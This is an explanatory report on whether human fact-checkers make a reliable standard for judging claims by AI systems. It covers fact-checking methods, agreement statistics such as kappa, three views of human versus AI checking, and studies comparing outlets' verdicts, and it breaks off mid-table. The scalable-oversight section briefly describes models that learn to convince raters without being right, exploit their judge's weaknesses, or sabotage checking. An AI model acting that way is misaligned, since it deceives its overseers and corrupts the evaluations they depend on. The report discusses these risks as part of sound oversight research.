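# How reliable human fact-checkers are as a standard for judging what AI systems claim

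## What it means to use human fact-checkers as a baseline

Fact-checking means researching a public statement and judging whether it is true. Newspapers have long checked their own copy before printing it. Independent organisations that check what politicians, media and social media users say are more recent. In the United States, FactCheck.org began in 2003 and PolitiFact in 2007. By May 2024 there were 439 such projects in 111 countries, according to *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), an interview study with ten professionals from five continents.

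Human fact-checking is now also used to check what language models such as ChatGPT write. These models can produce fluent text that contains false statements, and the people who build, test or rely on them mostly use human judgement to find the errors. They may hire professional fact-checkers, whose job or training is to research claims, or lay checkers, who have no such training and are often paid online workers. Some use another language model as an AI checker and test it by comparing its judgements with those of people. Human judgement is the baseline in each case, and how far it can be relied on depends on how people reach their judgements and how others then use them.

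In this report, a claim is a single statement that someone can check against evidence. A verdict is a checker's judgement of that claim, such as true, false, misleading or not enough evidence.

### The steps of a fact-check

Fact-checking organisations describe broadly the same process, which begins with choosing a claim. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), PolitiFact's staff ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it and whether a typical listener would wonder if it is true. The British organisation Full Fact gives priority to claims that could do the most harm, according to its guide *How we fact check*, and can go through only what it calls a tiny fraction of the material in circulation. Fact-checkers therefore do not work on a random sample of claims (*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*,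 2026), and they do not publish every investigation. Writers at FactCheck.org typically drop a claim once it turns out to be true, according to the researcher Lucas Graves, whose observations appear in Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*. As a result, published fact-checks lean towards claims that are not true. In a count cited by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*, "True" and "Mostly True" verdicts made up 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those at Snopes, another American site.

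The checker then has to decide what the claim means. Under PolitiFact's principles, staff consider the exact wording, the remarks around it and the point the speaker was trying to make. If a statement contains several assertions, they look at each one before rating the whole. They judge the statement on the information available when the speaker made it. A single word can decide the rating. Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology* describes a claim that the site rated false because it rested on the word "illegally". Full Fact also examines the assumption behind a claim, since accurate figures can support a misleading point, and it tries to contact the claimant to ask for a source.

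Finding evidence was the core of the job for the professional fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed. They looked for primary sources such as court documents, official statistics and original footage. One journalist avoided citing news reports because the media add interpretation. When the documents did not answer the question, the fact-checkers wrote to officials or academics who might. Full Fact aims for at least two sources on the central claim unless only one relevant source exists.

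Fact-checking organisations have no common format for their verdicts. PolitiFact has six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, its label for ridiculous falsehoods. Full Fact writes a short conclusion. FactCheck.org has no rating scale, because its leadership considered such scales subjective. These differences are one reason two organisations can reach different verdicts on the same statement.

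Finally, colleagues review the work. At Full Fact another researcher reads everything before publication, and at Check Your Fact the editor researches the claim independently. A PolitiFact writer only recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides it. According to Ballotpedia, Graves sat in on 25 of these panels and found that two of three editors had to agree, that they were usually unanimous, and that a meeting often took 10 to 15 minutes but occasionally several hours. At RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia the whole team discusses the verdict, according to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). A published verdict is thus an institution's judgment, and a study that asks one fact-checker to judge a claim alone leaves out this review.

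### How checking an AI answer differs

A language model's answer usually makes many assertions over several sentences, so checking it starts with splitting it up. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model breaks each sentence into separate claims, and a search module retrieves passages for each claim from Wikipedia or the web. A verifier, which can be a model or a person, labels each claim supported or not supported based on its passages. A program then combines the labels into a judgement of the whole answer.

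Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people judge claims made by language models. They collected two answers from a pool of eleven models to each of 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. A language model split the 170 answers into claims, 11.3 per answer on average, and three annotators from a professional labelling company judged every claim. For example, an answer to the question whether ambulances are free in Japan included the claim that calling one normally incurs a fee, which the annotators marked as refuted. Only a quarter of the 1,913 claims answered the question directly, and most of the rest were supplementary detail.

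Splitting an answer badly into claims can make the verdict wrong before anyone looks for evidence. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models handle political news, therefore keeps only claims that make sense on their own, are specific enough to verify, contain one assertion and preserve the meaning of the answer. Current models split answers fairly well. When two researchers inspected 410 claims from 15 answers for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), they found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that a reader could not interpret without the surrounding text.

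A harder problem is deciding how finely to split an answer into claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that the number of claims changes the score. An answer with one false statement is 80% accurate if it is split into five claims and 90% accurate if it is split into ten. Whether we count claims or answers matters even more. In the results of Wilde and colleagues, an AI checker found 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's claims to be false, but 41.1% of the model's answers contained at least one such claim.

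Almost none of these claims comes with an existing verdict. A politician's favourite statistic may already have its own PolitiFact article, but a supplementary detail in a chatbot's answer does not, and Niwa and colleagues had to start from scratch on every claim. Their annotators also worked under conditions that a newsroom would find narrow:

- There was no claimant to ask for a source, so the annotators took the intended meaning from the question and the full answer.
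- They judged each claim as of a fixed date, because the correct answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.
- They used up to ten web pages per claim, which a search had collected in advance from a list of 1,397 approved domains. The researchers left out PDF files, because long documents take too much time to read, and two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have given the verdict away.

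With these resources, the annotators could not decide whether 29% of the claims were true, although they nearly always had pages to read. Of the claims they could decide, 79% were true. PolitiFact's archive has nearly the reverse mix of true and false claims, so a checker's record on published fact-checks is weak evidence of how well the same checker will do on AI answers.

Fact-checkers' verdicts also depend on the labelling rules. Niwa and colleagues had a separate label for claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Wilde and colleagues told their experts to reserve "false" for clear contradictions and to mark everything else "true", including doubtful cases. A claim that counts as undecided in the Japanese data would therefore often count as true in the news data, even if both groups of checkers interpreted the same evidence in the same way.

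### Three uses of human verdicts

The word "baseline" covers three different jobs.

**Reference labels for a benchmark.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test items on which researchers score models. Each item needs a reference label, the verdict that the researchers treat as correct, so the baseline here is an answer key. Building one normally takes several checkers and a rule for settling their disagreements. In Wilde and colleagues' test set, at least two specialists judged each claim, and a more senior expert decided where they differed, a step known as adjudication. Niwa and colleagues mostly used a mechanical rule. A verdict with evidence behind it overrode "not enough information", so one annotator who found a relevant passage could override two who had not, and a majority vote settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted".

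Benchmark reports also use "human baseline" to mean the score people get when they take the test themselves. If the same kind of people wrote the answer key, that score largely measures how well they agree with one another. Such a test cannot show that a model is more accurate than the people who wrote the key, because every answer that differs from the key lowers the model's score.

Developers can use human verdicts as a training signal by rewarding a model for claims that people marked true and penalising it for claims they marked false. People cannot label enough text to do this directly, so developers usually use another model that has learned to imitate the human verdicts. Wilde and colleagues built a judge of this kind. They ran an AI checker on about 200 claims with expert labels, looked for where it disagreed with the experts, had an AI coding agent revise its instructions, and repeated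 the process. They use the checker to score models and do not train on it, but a developer who rewarded a model for claims the checker accepted would be training indirectly on the experts' verdicts. Training on this baseline moves the model towards whatever the human fact-checkers accept, including their mistakes.

**Supervision of a model in use.** A person checks a model's output before publishing it or acting on it. One journalist in the study by Warren and colleagues said that if an AI tool gave her a verdict with sources, she would still open each source to make sure it said what the tool reported. Others ran the same image or video through several detection tools and compared the results. There is no answer key, and the person's verdict decides whether the claim goes through. The baseline is therefore the protection that human checking gives by itself, measured by the share of false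 claims a person would catch and the share of true ones they would wrongly hold back. Anyone who proposes to add an AI checker, or to replace the person with one, has to compare the new arrangement with that baseline. Speed also matters, because a correct verdict can't protect anyone if it arrives after publication.

### Agreement and kappa

Most studies of checkers report agreement, the share of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict. It requires no knowledge of the truth, which makes it cheap to measure. Its weakness is that two people will often agree by accident, especially if one verdict is much more common than the other. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, which *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) explains as the excess of agreement over chance. The measure is called kappa:

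kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two checkers judge the same 100 claims, each calls 90 of them true, and they agree on 84. Their verdicts must then divide as follows.

| | Checker B: true | Checker B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A: true | 82 | 8 | 90 |
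| Checker A: false | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the checkers had assigned verdicts at random in these proportions, both would have said "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the claims and "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a chance agreement of 82%. They actually agreed on 84%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. Kappa is this low because they rarely agreed on which claims were false. In the table, at least one checker called 18 of the claims false, but both did so for only two of those.

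The same 84% can mean something quite different. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 replies by Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, according to whether Grok had called a post true, false or mixed or had declined to say. The two agreed on 84% of the replies, and kappa was 0.76. The replies were spread over several categories, so chance agreement was only about one third. (Reading off what Grok had answered is also an easier task than finding out whether it was right.)

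Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is too strict when one verdict dominates. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) reports Kilem Gwet's objection to the way kappa estimates chance agreement, and the reply of Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to achieve when nearly all the cases are alike. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, is 0.80 for the two checkers in the table. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) stresses that chance agreement is never observed and has to be derived from a model of how the verdicts would have fallen by chance. AC1 uses a different model from kappa, so it is not a corrected version of it. Kappa's strictness is useful for AI answers, where false claims are usually the minority and are the ones that matter. Kappa is easiest to interpret alongside the raw agreement and the share of each verdict.

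Two measures related to kappa are common in this literature. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more checkers, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of checkers and allows for missing verdicts. Wilde and colleagues report an alpha of 0.39 for their experts on whether claims were true, against 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral. This is surprising, since one would expect facts to be easier to agree on. The way alpha is calculated may explain part of the difference. About 20% of the test claims were false, and if the individual verdicts were split the same way, an alpha of 0.39 would correspond to raw agreement of roughly 80%.

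### What agreement implies about accuracy

Accuracy is how often a checker's verdict matches the truth or, in practice, the reference label. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) observes that researchers commonly take high agreement as a sign of good labels. Under certain conditions this inference is sound and can even be quantified.

Take two checkers who judge yes/no claims, each with the same accuracy *a* on every claim, and assume that their errors are independent. They are both right with probability *a*² and both wrong with probability (1 − *a*)². On a yes/no question two wrong verdicts are the same verdict, so the checkers agree in both cases:

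agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 73% then implies an accuracy of about 84%, since 0.84² + 0.16² is 0.73. Agreement of 90% implies about 95%. Each checker is right more often than the two agree, because they disagree whenever just one of them is wrong. However, two checkers who were each right only 16% of the time would also agree on 73% of claims, and ruling that out requires outside evidence, such as a few claims with known answers.

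The formula also shows that a checker can have high accuracy and still be wrong about most of the claims they call false. For the two checkers in the table, agreement of 84% implies an accuracy of 91%. If each checker has that accuracy and calls ten claims in 100 false, then only one or two of the 100 claims can be false, and eight or nine of each checker's ten "false" verdicts are mistakes. Someone who called every claim true without reading it would be more accurate than either checker.

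Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) defines two labellers as independent when their errors on items with the same true label are uncorrelated, so that one labeller's mistake doesn't help predict the other's. Fact-checkers who search the same web for the same claim will often not meet that condition. If the same outdated pages mislead both checkers on 20 claims out of 100 and they get the rest right, they agree on all 100 but are wrong on 20. Claims that are hard for everyone have a similar effect. Suppose half the claims are so easy that neither checker makes a mistake, and half are so hard that both guess. They will agree on 75% of the claims, and the formula would then give an accuracy of 85%, but their real accuracy is 75%.

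A study's design can cause its annotators to share errors. To check their labels, Niwa and colleagues asked two more annotators to judge 50 of the claims again, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. But the new annotators were given the passage that the original judgement was based on, so the figure shows that people read the same passage in the same way. If the first annotators had missed a better source, the new ones could not have noticed.

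Disagreement can also mislead, since two checkers may differ without either having a fact wrong. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers one way to tell these cases from errors. Its annotators labeled how pairs of sentences relate, explained their labels, and later reviewed everyone's explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had given it still stood by it, and the remaining differences counted as legitimate variation. Much of the disagreement among Wilde and colleagues' experts seems legitimate in this sense, since most of it concerned how strictly to apply the standard. For example, they disagreed over whether the evidence was enough to say that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure. The answer key still contains only the label the senior expert decided on, so a checker who applies the standard differently is marked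 wrong on that claim.

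## Three views of human verification as a standard

When an AI checker and a human expert disagree about a claim, people who work on the problem hold broadly three views on how to settle it. Fact-checking organisations such as Full Fact treat trained people's verdicts as the standard AI systems should meet (the human-standard view). Others think AI checkers already do the work better, so people should at most review the results (the AI-first view). Some AI safety researchers think neither is good enough alone and want to combine them in a way that makes fewer mistakes than either (the combination view).

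### Trained people as the standard

Full Fact is building the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, a test of AI models based on this principle. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* says that because so many people now get information from chatbots, the accuracy of the answers matters to the public as much as the accuracy of broadcasters or official statistics. The charity wants trust in these products to rest on evidence instead of marketing, and it does not think the companies can supply that evidence themselves. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, agrees with the head of Microsoft AI that auditors must come from outside the companies.

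Full Fact's benchmark relies on human judgement both for the reference answers and for the scoring. Full Fact prepared reference answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Its fact-checkers and data scientists then put the same questions to the models every day for ten weeks. The models were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The team scored the responses by hand on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which includes whether an answer on a political question is balanced. A program could do some of the consistency checks, but judging balance requires an editor. Full Fact says it applies the same standards to the models as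 to politicians and the media.

One argument for this standard is accountability. Full Fact's *Who we are* says that fact-checkers, like anyone else who makes serious claims in public, should get the facts right, back them up with evidence and correct mistakes. The benchmark's questions and reference answers are in an appendix to the report, so a reader who thinks the answer on asylum support is wrong can point to the passage and complain. A chatbot's verdict has no author who would have to respond. However, this argument applies much better to published fact-checks than to human labels in general, because the annotators who label a dataset are usually anonymous and their reasoning is often unpublished.

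Trained people can also weigh context. Full Fact's annotators faulted some answers for giving the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Each statement in such an answer may have a good source, so the checker has to know what is missing. Full Fact uses AI mainly to find claims, which it says fact-checkers around the world then check. According to the newsletter News Machines, the charity publishes no AI-written text, because someone would have to fact-check that too.

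The most important argument for using human fact-checkers to test AI is that people do not make the same mistakes as the models. In February 2026 Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about claims just before publishing its own verdicts on them. It counted 39 major errors in five months, and in several cases two or more models made the same one. ChatGPT and all three versions of Gemini mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one of a May 2026 march, so checking any of these four against another would not have revealed the error.

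Google and OpenAI objected to the design. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its public website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI said Full Fact had used a developer interface and had supplied links to posts instead of the images, which is not how most people use ChatGPT. The trial also took Full Fact's verdicts as correct, so it could not have revealed a case where the reporter was wrong and the models were right.

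Some of the models corrected themselves after Full Fact published its articles, and cited them. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar effect in an experiment. Researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact's articles along with the claims to be judged, and the best set-up more than tripled its score. This supports the human-standard view in one way, since AI checkers evidently depend on human work and might get worse if it stopped. But if a chatbot agrees with a fact-checker after publication, that is weak evidence that either is right, because the chatbot may be repeating the article, including any mistakes in it.

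For some questions there may be no alternative to human judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, and wrote that they had to treat human judgement as the truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. Experienced researchers often disagreed about the proposals, so the test keeps only comparisons on which people tended to agree. Factual claims are easier to verify, since a document can sometimes settle them. Where no document does, a fact-checking benchmark has the same problem, and leaving out the disputed claims makes the human standard look more reliable than it is.

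Supporters of this view have also done little to measure how often human checkers are wrong. The technology news site The Decoder made this point about a study in which BBC journalists judged AI assistants' answers about the news, and suggested adding independent reviewers and counting how often humans make similar mistakes. A list of AI errors shows that the models are unreliable, but without that comparison we can't tell whether people would have done better.

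### AI checkers first, people as reviewers

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist with eight years' experience building automated fact-checkers, makes the most forthright case for putting AI first. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes his trial of an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a series of searches and checks on its own. He had built it in about a month and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. In November he collected 82 new photographs circulating on X, some authentic and some fake, some accurately captioned and some not, and ran the agent on them overnight.

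One of the pictures supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent could not read SynthID, a hidden watermark that some AI companies put in images their tools generate, so it had to find other evidence. It found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed green Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would reach North American shops in June 2005. Another picture showed the wrestler John Cena in a red dress. The agent found the original photograph that someone had altered to make it, and matched the two by details such as a truck's taillight and the pattern on a wall.

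Caulfield thinks even an experienced fact-checker would have struggled to get to the Xbox release date. Many of the other checks were routine and relied on older fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. He considers this normal, because most fact-checking consists of finding and linking earlier work. People do this slowly, and may spend an hour on a claim before discovering that someone else has already checked it. An agent can do both kinds of search in bulk, unattended. It also attaches its sources, and opening the publisher's announcement takes far less time than thinking to look for it. Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process, and he expects the profession to thrive.

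Other recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on.

Caulfield read all 82 checks and found them brilliant, but he does not say how many contained mistakes. Full Fact published the number of errors but not the number of answers, so neither source gives an error rate. Caulfield was also judging a tool he had built. Even if he had found no mistakes in the 82 checks, the true error rate could be as high as about 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. The trial also used viral photographs, many of which had already been debunked, unlike most claims in a chatbot's answer.

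Caulfield writes that the agent's work "requires human validation", and he added a watermark check by hand to a couple of the results. How well validation works depends on what the reviewer does. Someone who reads the agent's report can confirm that the Xbox announcement exists and has the right date. To find a better source that the agent missed, they would have to search for themselves, which would use up much of the time the agent saved. The annotators who rechecked the Japanese labels from the original evidence had the same limitation.

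If the AI-first view is right, human labels should not be treated as an answer key, because when a good agent and a paid annotator disagree, the annotator is more likely to be wrong. Confirming this requires a new investigation of the disputed claims, using the evidence both sides found, since scoring the agent against the annotator's labels cannot show that the labels are wrong. So far, a person has usually made the final decision in such investigations, so the evidence that people are the weaker checkers still depends largely on human judgment.

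### A combination better than either

Researchers at Google DeepMind took up fact-checking because of a problem in training AI. If the people who rate a model's answers cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one, the model can learn to convince them without being right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) want to use AI to help people supervise AI, including models more capable than their supervisors. They call this amplified oversight, but it is more commonly called scalable oversight.

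In a talk called *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers gave three reasons her team chose factual accuracy as its test case: false statements by AI are a real safety problem, people already find them hard to catch, and the truth of a claim is more objective than the quality of an answer. The team's raters were worse at fact-checking than its AI checker, which was worse than expert fact-checkers. The team hoped that raters and AI together could match the experts. The combination view therefore still relies on expert verdicts to test whether a combination works.

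Bridgers, Jain and colleagues describe two ways of combining people with AI. In rater assistance, a person gives the verdict with help from an AI that points out flaws or does part of the work. In hybridization, people and an AI checker judge claims separately, and a rule determines whose verdict to use for each claim. One such rule, confidence-based routing, uses the AI's verdict when the AI is confident and sends the remaining claims to people.

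Routing uncertain claims to people can improve accuracy even when people are less accurate than the AI overall. Suppose an AI checker judges 100 claims and is confident about 80 of them. It gets 78 of those 80 right but only 11 of the other 20, for a total of 89. People working alone would get 64 of the 80 and 14 of the 20, for a total of 78. If people judge only the 20 uncertain claims, the total is 78 + 14 = 92. For this to work, the AI has to be less confident about the claims it is likely to get wrong, and people have to judge those claims more accurately than the AI does. Both conditions held in Jain and colleagues' experiment, and the combination was a few points more accurate than the AI alone.

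The example also shows that the benefit is fragile. If the next version of the AI checker gets 15 of the 20 uncertain claims right, it scores 93 alone but only 92 when those claims go to people. This illustrates the main objection to the combination view, that people add little once AI is better overall. Jain and colleagues concede much of it. They cite a review finding that people have more trouble adding value when the AI alone performs better, and they call a future in which AI alone beats human-AI teams "the default trajectory". Fortune (2025) and Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* also question the common belief that people and AI together always do best.

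Jain and colleagues still expect people to remain necessary, for reasons of capability, values and trust. AI abilities are uneven, so an AI checker that is better than people on average may have weaknesses that people do not share. A model in training can learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses, and two different kinds of judge should be harder to fool than one. Human values change, and people are the source of information about them. Advanced AI systems might also deliberately sabotage the checking. People can be dishonest too, but institutions have much more experience of guarding against human dishonesty.

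The argument from values is the least relevant to fact-checking, because people can decide what they value but not whether calling an ambulance in Japan incurs a fee. It does apply to questions such as how misleading an accurate statement must be to deserve a bad rating. The arguments from capability and trust apply more directly, especially when the AI checker is closely related to the model being tested and may share its blind spots.

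A reader of the post by Bridgers and colleagues argued that an AI good enough at prediction could predict what a human committee would say about a proposal, so the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers asked in reply how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate, and said that finding out would take some form of human input. They were arguing about values, but a similar difficulty arises with facts. Once an AI checker is better than the best available people, human labels can no longer confirm that it is better. Jain and colleagues expect reference labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and say that researchers may have to find new ways of producing them.

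Jain has since left Google DeepMind and started a nonprofit, Sampura Research, with Joshua Jacob, who also worked at Google. According to Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), they have raised or secured pledges of nearly $11 million. Their first goal is to build better "judges", their term for any system, human, AI or both, that assesses whether an AI has behaved correctly and as people would want. They say that most researchers in the field replace human judges with language models, partly because this is cheaper and faster, and that this leaves human strengths unused. A public leaderboard will compare hybrid judges with AI-only judges and with people. The founders accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI, but want to test this before anyone assumes it.

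It is uncertain how far the fact-checking work will carry over to this larger goal. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that Jain and colleagues studied only one domain and one type of task, while real oversight means detecting harm across many. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told Bloomberg that the industry already relies too much on general benchmarks and should test specific uses. Sampura's founders point out that even a perfect judge can go wrong if its instructions are incomplete, a difficulty fact-checkers also have with labelling rules.

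### Where the views part

The holders of these views are partly doing different jobs. Full Fact wants to tell the public which chatbots to trust, Caulfield wants to get through a flood of doctored images, and Jain wants a reliable signal for training and supervising models. A standard could be good enough for one of these purposes and not for another. But they also differ on questions that evidence can help to answer:

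- What does it mean when professional fact-checkers disagree? If it is usually because one of them has made a mistake, their verdicts are a poor answer key. If they mostly differ in how strict they are, the verdicts are still useful.
- Are groups of lay checkers good enough? Full Fact's *Crowdsourced Factchecking* allows crowds a role but says that what they do is not yet fact-checking. Jain and colleagues recruited their raters online without selecting them for fact-checking skill, so their approach needs such people to be good at something the AI is not.
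- What errors do human labels hide? If there are many, AI checkers may be better than their scores suggest.
- How much does human checking cost? If Full Fact put all 22 questions to five models every day for ten weeks, it collected 7,700 answers, and that is for a very short list of questions. Caulfield's agent would have an obvious advantage here even if it were only as accurate as a person.
- Who is more accurate, and on which claims? The AI-first view needs AI checkers to be better across nearly all of the work. For the combination view it is enough that people are better on some claims and that someone can tell in advance which ones.
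- Does AI help mislead the people it is meant to help? Over-reliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, would weaken both Caulfield's human validation and DeepMind's rater assistance.
- Can a flawed standard still supervise a model? Scattered mistakes may largely cancel out over thousands of claims, but a mistake that checkers keep making will not.

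## How far professional fact-checkers agree

Most research on agreement between professional fact-checkers compares verdicts that two or more outlets have published on the same statement. The results range from 64% agreement to almost 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers counted agreement.

### Comparisons of published verdicts

In 2013 Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that the ways fact-checkers choose statements, weigh evidence and reach verdicts fall short of scientific standards. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) with a study that found high consistency among the verdicts of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker column on advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*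 gives figures for 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012 that at least two of these outlets had checked. Agreement was between 95% and 100% for every combination of outlets, which works out at about three disagreements in 150 claims.

However, Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same verdict, so two outlets counted as agreeing even if one rated a claim half true and the other rated it false. She told Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, that she did this because her earlier work had found little correspondence between PolitiFact's scale and the Post's. That is a fair reason to merge the ratings, but merging them makes agreement very easy to reach. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims they already suspect, so two outlets will often both find something wrong.

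Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They read what the same three outlets had published on climate change, racism and the national debt, and found substantial differences in both the questions the outlets asked and the answers they gave. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, summarise the results: the outlets agreed that climate change exists, disagreed about the debt, and could not be compared on racism because only PolitiFact had covered it. But the study compared whole subjects, and two outlets can leave different impressions of the national debt because they checked different remarks about it. Such differences are a problem for a reader who wants to understand the debt, but they are weak evidence on whether two checkers would give the same claim the same verdict.

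Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact with 325 by the Post, all of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Two people searched them by hand and found 77 statements that both outlets had checked. The ratings were the same for 49 of these, or 64%. According to the Wikipedia article *Fact checking*, another 22 had close ratings, which leaves six that were further apart. The outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". Lim attributed some of the disagreement to politicians, who often word their statements ambiguously on purpose.

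### The fact-checkers' reply

A draft of Lim's paper had already annoyed the fact-checkers in 2017. Lim wrote in the abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, that the kappa was 0.52, much lower than social scientists would accept from people coding data. Lim also reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings, which led some news sites to run headlines saying that fact-checkers could not agree on the truth.

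Poynter attributed the 14 to how Lim had grouped the ratings. Lim had put both outlets' ratings on a five-step scale and then split the scale into true and false. The Post gives misleading statements one to four Pinocchios, with four for the worst. Its Two Pinocchios and PolitiFact's "Half True" counted as true, while Three Pinocchios and "Mostly False" counted as false, so ratings one step apart could count as opposites. On the full scale, neither outlet had given one of the two lowest ratings to a statement that the other considered entirely true.

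Glenn Kessler, who wrote the Fact Checker until 2025, said that the line between Two and Three Pinocchios was fuzzy and that the study failed to capture this. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, called the matching between the two rating scales too rigid. In her view, Two Pinocchios could correspond to either "Half True" or "Mostly False", and One Pinocchio to either "Mostly True" or "Half True".

They were right that "completely opposite" was the wrong description. But their point about neighbouring ratings applies to only seven of the 15 statements that, by Poynter's own count, fell on opposite sides of the cut. The ratings for the other eight must have been at least two steps apart.

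The reply also raises a problem for anyone using published ratings as an answer key. A benchmark usually has two or three labels, so its builders have to choose where to divide the rating scale, as Lim did. If Two Pinocchios can mean either "Half True" or "Mostly False", the label on a middling claim depends partly on which outlet checked it.

Converting the ratings can also introduce errors. For *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) collected 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations and converted the verdicts to six standard ratings. They matched 68 short verdicts to these ratings by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks. For the rest, they trained a language model to predict the rating, and it was right 85% of the time in a test. They corrected the lowest-confidence predictions, but some of the remaining labels will differ from what the fact-checker concluded.

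### Two outlets on Donald Trump

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, also compared PolitiFact with the Post, using statements Donald Trump made during his first term. They searched the Post's database of 30,573 false or misleading claims for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated "Half True" or worse. They could not find 116 of them, or 22.6%.

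Ratings from The Washington Post and PolitiFact could be compared directly for 109 statements. Their correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. Most differences were of one category, and only six were of two. When Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave the claim four Pinocchios, but PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

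Markowitz and colleagues concluded that the outlets differ in what they check and how harshly they grade it, but almost never disagree on whether a statement is true or false. Their main comparison could hardly have found such disagreement, because the Post's database contains only statements that its staff had faulted, and the researchers searched it only for statements that PolitiFact had also faulted. Any statement that PolitiFact faulted but the Post found acceptable would have been missing from the database.

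Some of the 116 missing statements may be disagreements of this kind, since the Post was trying to cover everything Trump said in public. Statements that PolitiFact rated "Half True" were missing 35% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with worse ratings, as one would expect if the Post had let some of the milder cases pass. However, the correlation probably understates agreement, because the comparison left out true statements, on which the outlets might easily have agreed.

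Two smaller checks are more informative because they could have revealed contradictions. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True", only one was in the Post's database. In a random sample of 100 statements checked by PolitiFact, Snopes had also checked eight and FactCheck.org 21, and neither contradicted PolitiFact on any of them. With only 29 comparisons, however, the true rate of contradiction could still be as high as about 10%.

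### One contradiction in 749 claims

Lee and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using 11,639 fact-checks by Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. A program compared the wording of the claims, giving more weight to rare words, and paired those that were similar enough. They had chosen the method and the similarity threshold by testing them on statements Lim had matched by hand.

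The program found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The two outlets gave identical ratings to 521 of these, or 69.6%. Merging "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False" raised agreement only to 74.2%. Altuncu and colleagues cite a similar result from Brazil, where five organisations published 600 fact-checks during the 2022 presidential election. The organisations agreed on the verdict in 97 of the 142 fact-checks that overlapped, or 68%. Before any adjustment, outlets seem to give the same rating about two thirds of the time.

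Lee and colleagues then read the 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
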